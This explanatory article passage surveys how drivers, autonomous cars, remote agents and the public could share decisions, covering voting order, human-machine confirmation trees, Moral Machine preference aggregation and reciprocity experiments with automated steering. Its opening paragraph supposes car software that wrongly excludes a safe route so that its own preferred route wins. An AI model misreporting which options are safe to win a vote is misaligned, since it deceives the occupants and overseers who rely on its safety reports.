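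The safety constraint protects the occupants, but it also affects which route wins. If it removed the coast road (B) instead, the mountain pass, which is the car's first choice, would win. Software that both votes and reports which options are safe could therefore make the mountain pass win by wrongly excluding the coast road. A maker should keep the safety check separate from the car's preferences and record the reason for each exclusion.

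The order of voting, which in a car is chosen by whoever writes the software, can matter just as much. If the three first vote between the motorway and the coast road, and the winner then faces the pass, the pass wins. If they start with the coast road and the pass, the motorway wins, and if they start with the pass and the motorway, the coast road wins.

Rossi had worked on this kind of problem well before the 2016 programme. *CP nets*, by Rossi, Venable and Walsh, extended CP-nets to several agents, with voting-based methods for combining their preferences.

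### Two voters tie whenever they disagree

Most journeys have fewer voters than this example. When one driver and one car disagree about two options, each option gets one vote, so majority rule always produces a tie.

When the driver and the car's software disagree, no voting rule can choose between their options without favouring one voter or one option. Suppose a rule treats both voters alike and both options alike. The driver wants to overtake, the software favours staying behind, and the rule chooses overtaking. If the driver and the software swap views, the rule must choose staying behind, because only the options have changed places. But each option still has one vote, so a rule that ignores who cast which vote must also choose overtaking again, which is a contradiction.

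When the driver and the automation disagree, a veto can give one of them the final decision. They can also follow a default, such as staying behind the vehicle ahead unless both agree to overtake. Alternatively, they can look for a compromise, as in Rothfuß's negotiation models, or call in a third party.

The third party that arbitrates between the driver's plan and the automation's can be software. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) describes a system that does this with an AI model trained on images and text. The model receives three camera frames taken half a second apart, a description of the surroundings, and information such as the car's speed and how attentive the driver is. In an online survey, 38 people judged 40 simulated driving scenarios using the same information, first acting as arbitrators and then rating the system's plan. The system's decisions closely matched their preferences. The respondents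 were 26.5 years old on average, with 3.3 years of driving experience, and had no time limit.

This kind of software is also less neutral than a third person would be. Its maker decides how much weight to give the driver's attentiveness, and if the software relies on the same cameras as the automation, it can miss the same hazards.

### A second human as tie-breaker

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a human and a machine first decide independently. If they agree, that decision stands. If they disagree, a second human decides.

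For two options and independent errors, let h be the probability that a human is right and m the probability that the machine is. The group's accuracy is

h·m + h²·(1 − m) + h·(1 − h)·m

The first term covers cases in which the first human and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases in which only one of them is right and the second human agrees with that one. With accuracies of 0.8 for each human and 0.9 for the machine, the terms are 0.72, 0.064 and 0.144, which add up to 0.928.

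| Who decides | Accuracy | Average number of humans needed |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 0.800 | 1 |
| Majority of three humans | 0.896 | 2.32 |
| Machine alone | 0.900 | 0 |
| Confirmation tree | 0.928 | 1.26 |

The group's advantage over the machine alone depends on how accurate each member is. If each human is right 80% of the time, a machine that is right more than about 94% of the time does better alone, because the second human then overrules it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The group's accuracy also depends on the humans judging independently. If the second human always sided with the first, the first human would decide every case, and accuracy would fall to 80%.

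Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three humans and needed 28 to 44% fewer human decisions. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. The researchers value the tree partly because a human approves every decision, which can matter for accountability even where it reduces accuracy somewhat.

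None of the data concerned driving, and a moving car lacks much of what the tree requires. A driver may be alone, and a passenger may be a child or asleep. A remote agent would need time to understand the scene, and a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres in five seconds. The first two decisions are also hard to keep independent, because a driver can see and feel what the car is about to do.

Collective decision-making is better suited to remote assistance for stationary robotaxis. If the Waymo at the Austin school bus had counted its own caution as a vote, its disagreement with the remote agent would have gone to a second agent while the car waited.

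For overtaking, a simpler rule may be safer than the tree. Suppose the driver correctly judges whether there is room to overtake 80% of the time and the car 90% of the time, both when there is room and when there isn't. If the car overtakes only when both judge that there is room, it pulls out in 2% of the unsafe cases, against 7.2% with the tree. However, it also stays behind in 28% of the safe cases instead of 7.2%. That seems worthwhile on a two-way road, where waiting causes a short delay, but not when the car is blocking an ambulance.

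### Votes collected before the drive

Another approach is to ask many people in advance. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. Their system has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The data contain about 18 million choices between two outcomes, made by 1.3 million people.
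2. Learn a model of each voter. It gives weights to 23 features, such as the number of people at risk and whether they are crossing legally, and adds them up into a score for each outcome.
3. Average the weights of all voters into a single model.
4. In a dilemma, choose the available outcome with the highest average score.

A car would use the system only if it could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it. The first three steps take place beforehand, because a car cannot consult millions of voter models in a split second. The fourth is a quick calculation. Giving each outcome a single score also rules out the circle in the junction example. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model, common voting rules such as plurality and the Borda count accept the outcome with the highest average score.

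Averaging can hide disagreement. Suppose two voters score outcome X one point above Y, and a third scores Y three points above X. The average favours Y. But in the underlying model, voters choose their higher-scored outcome more reliably when the score gap is larger, and X would get about 56% of the votes in a full election. Such mismatches were rare in the test, where the averaged model agreed with the full vote in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten.

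The MIT Media Lab's *A voting-based system for ethical decision making* says that the system's decision is likely to match the one all 1.3 million voters would make if asked. However, the test compared it only with a simulated vote based on models of the individual voters, each built from only about 14 answers. In trials with artificial voters, even models built from 30 answers each identified the right winner only 84.3% of the time.

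This system also differs from the collective decision Greene and colleagues described, because the people in the car have no special say. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) instead describes a method in which road users approaching a junction vote on what its traffic controller should aim for, such as shorter waiting times for everyone. If six vote for one aim and four for another, the controller pursues only the first under majority voting, while under proportional weighting it gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. People can vote on such aims before any emergency arises.

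### Are popular preferences a guide to ethics?

A widely shared preference may still be wrong. For example, Moral Machine's visitors tended to spare people of high social status over those of low status. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) add that mood and the wording of a question affect people's answers, and that majority rule can harm minorities. They quote the philosopher John Harris, who called the Moral Machine work "useless".

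People's answers also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. Participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) morally approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, but were less keen to buy one and disapproved of laws requiring them. Citizens and car buyers could therefore vote for opposite rules.

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the choice of features, which include gender and profession, is contentious, and that their data don't cover probabilities or degrees of harm. They expect errors by careless voters to cancel out in the average. Averaging can remove random mistakes but not a prejudice that many voters share. Recruiting better-informed voters is a stronger remedy. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100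 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Savulescu and colleagues think policymakers can neither adopt public preferences directly nor ignore them. Ethical theories contradict one another in these dilemmas, and philosophers' intuitions are also open to bias. Savulescu and colleagues propose using survey results as one input to a deliberation that also tests those preferences against ethical principles, giving more weight to public opinion where reasonable people disagree. On this view, a preference for saving people of one's own ethnic group gets no weight, however common it is. Greene and colleagues' hard and soft constraints could implement the outcome in a car, but people would still have to decide what those constraints should be.

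Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a project on combining people's safety preferences for AI systems. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) comes from that project.

### Give-and-take between drivers

A driver and a car can also agree on actions that leave other road users worse off. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) examines how driver assistance affects the way people treat other drivers. In pairs, 300 people steered small robot cars over the internet towards each other on a single-lane track. Each person earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. A car that left the track to let the other pass slowed by 75%, and players earned nothing if they crashed. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

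Some pairs drove manually with a collision warning. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle, or automatic steering, which swerved the car off the track at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| | Manual | Automatic braking | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver gave way, no messages (% of rounds) | 34.6 | 48.6 | 4.7 |
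| Drivers took turns, no messages (% of rounds) | 5.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Drivers took turns, messages possible (% of rounds) | 24.7 | 32.0 | 0 |
| Driver sent a message, when possible (% of occasions) | 42.3 | 27.7 | 15.3 |

Automatic braking gave people time to coordinate but left the decision to them. With automatic steering, both cars swerved if both drivers went straight, so the drivers did not need to decide and neither had much reason to give way first. With both systems on, pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, with or without messages.

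Automatic steering can remove the incentive to take turns. If an unobstructed run is worth 10 and giving way costs 4, two manual drivers who both go straight get 0, and two who take turns average 8. If an automatic swerve costs only 1, two drivers who always go straight get 9 each, more than they would get by taking turns. The results fit this explanation. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, even more than the manual pairs who took turns, and they had fewer collisions than manual drivers.

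The loss may appear only when the assistance is missing. In a further test, 15 pairs had automatic steering for five rounds and then drove manually for five. They did not reliably give way more often after the switch-off, but the sample was small. Drivers who have lost the habit of giving way could be a problem for cyclists or owners of older cars, who can't rely on an automatic swerve.

The experiment used toy cars, and each pair of participants met ten times. Shirado and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of a quiet neighbourhood but a weaker one of a busy motorway, where drivers rarely meet again. Real emergency steering also needs free space beside the road.

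### Time and testing

A car has the least time to hold a vote in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues address this by summarising votes beforehand, and a driver could likewise enter standing preferences before setting off. Both methods leave out what people notice at the moment of decision, such as a police officer waving traffic through, and this information is often the reason for consulting a human. Voting during the trip, like negotiation, suits choices that can wait, but a fixed priority or a safe default is better in a sudden hazard.

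Evidence from cars is scarce. Rossi and Mattei wrote in 2018 that most existing work focused on autonomous agents acting alone, and they did not settle how to turn the ideas of Greene and colleagues into working procedures for teams of humans and machines. The experiments on CP-nets, learned votes and the confirmation tree took place on computers, and Rothfuß tested negotiation with a simulated car.

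Simulators may be a poor guide to how drivers cooperate with one another. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, repeated the track game with 240 people, half driving robot cars and half virtual ones. Nobody in either setting took turns when automatic steering was on. Among manual drivers who could not send messages, pairs took turns in 15.3% of rounds with virtual cars and 4.7% with robot cars. When they could send messages, the figures were 17.3% and 24.7%. A simulator could therefore make drivers look more or less cooperative than they are on the road, depending on whether they can signal to each other.
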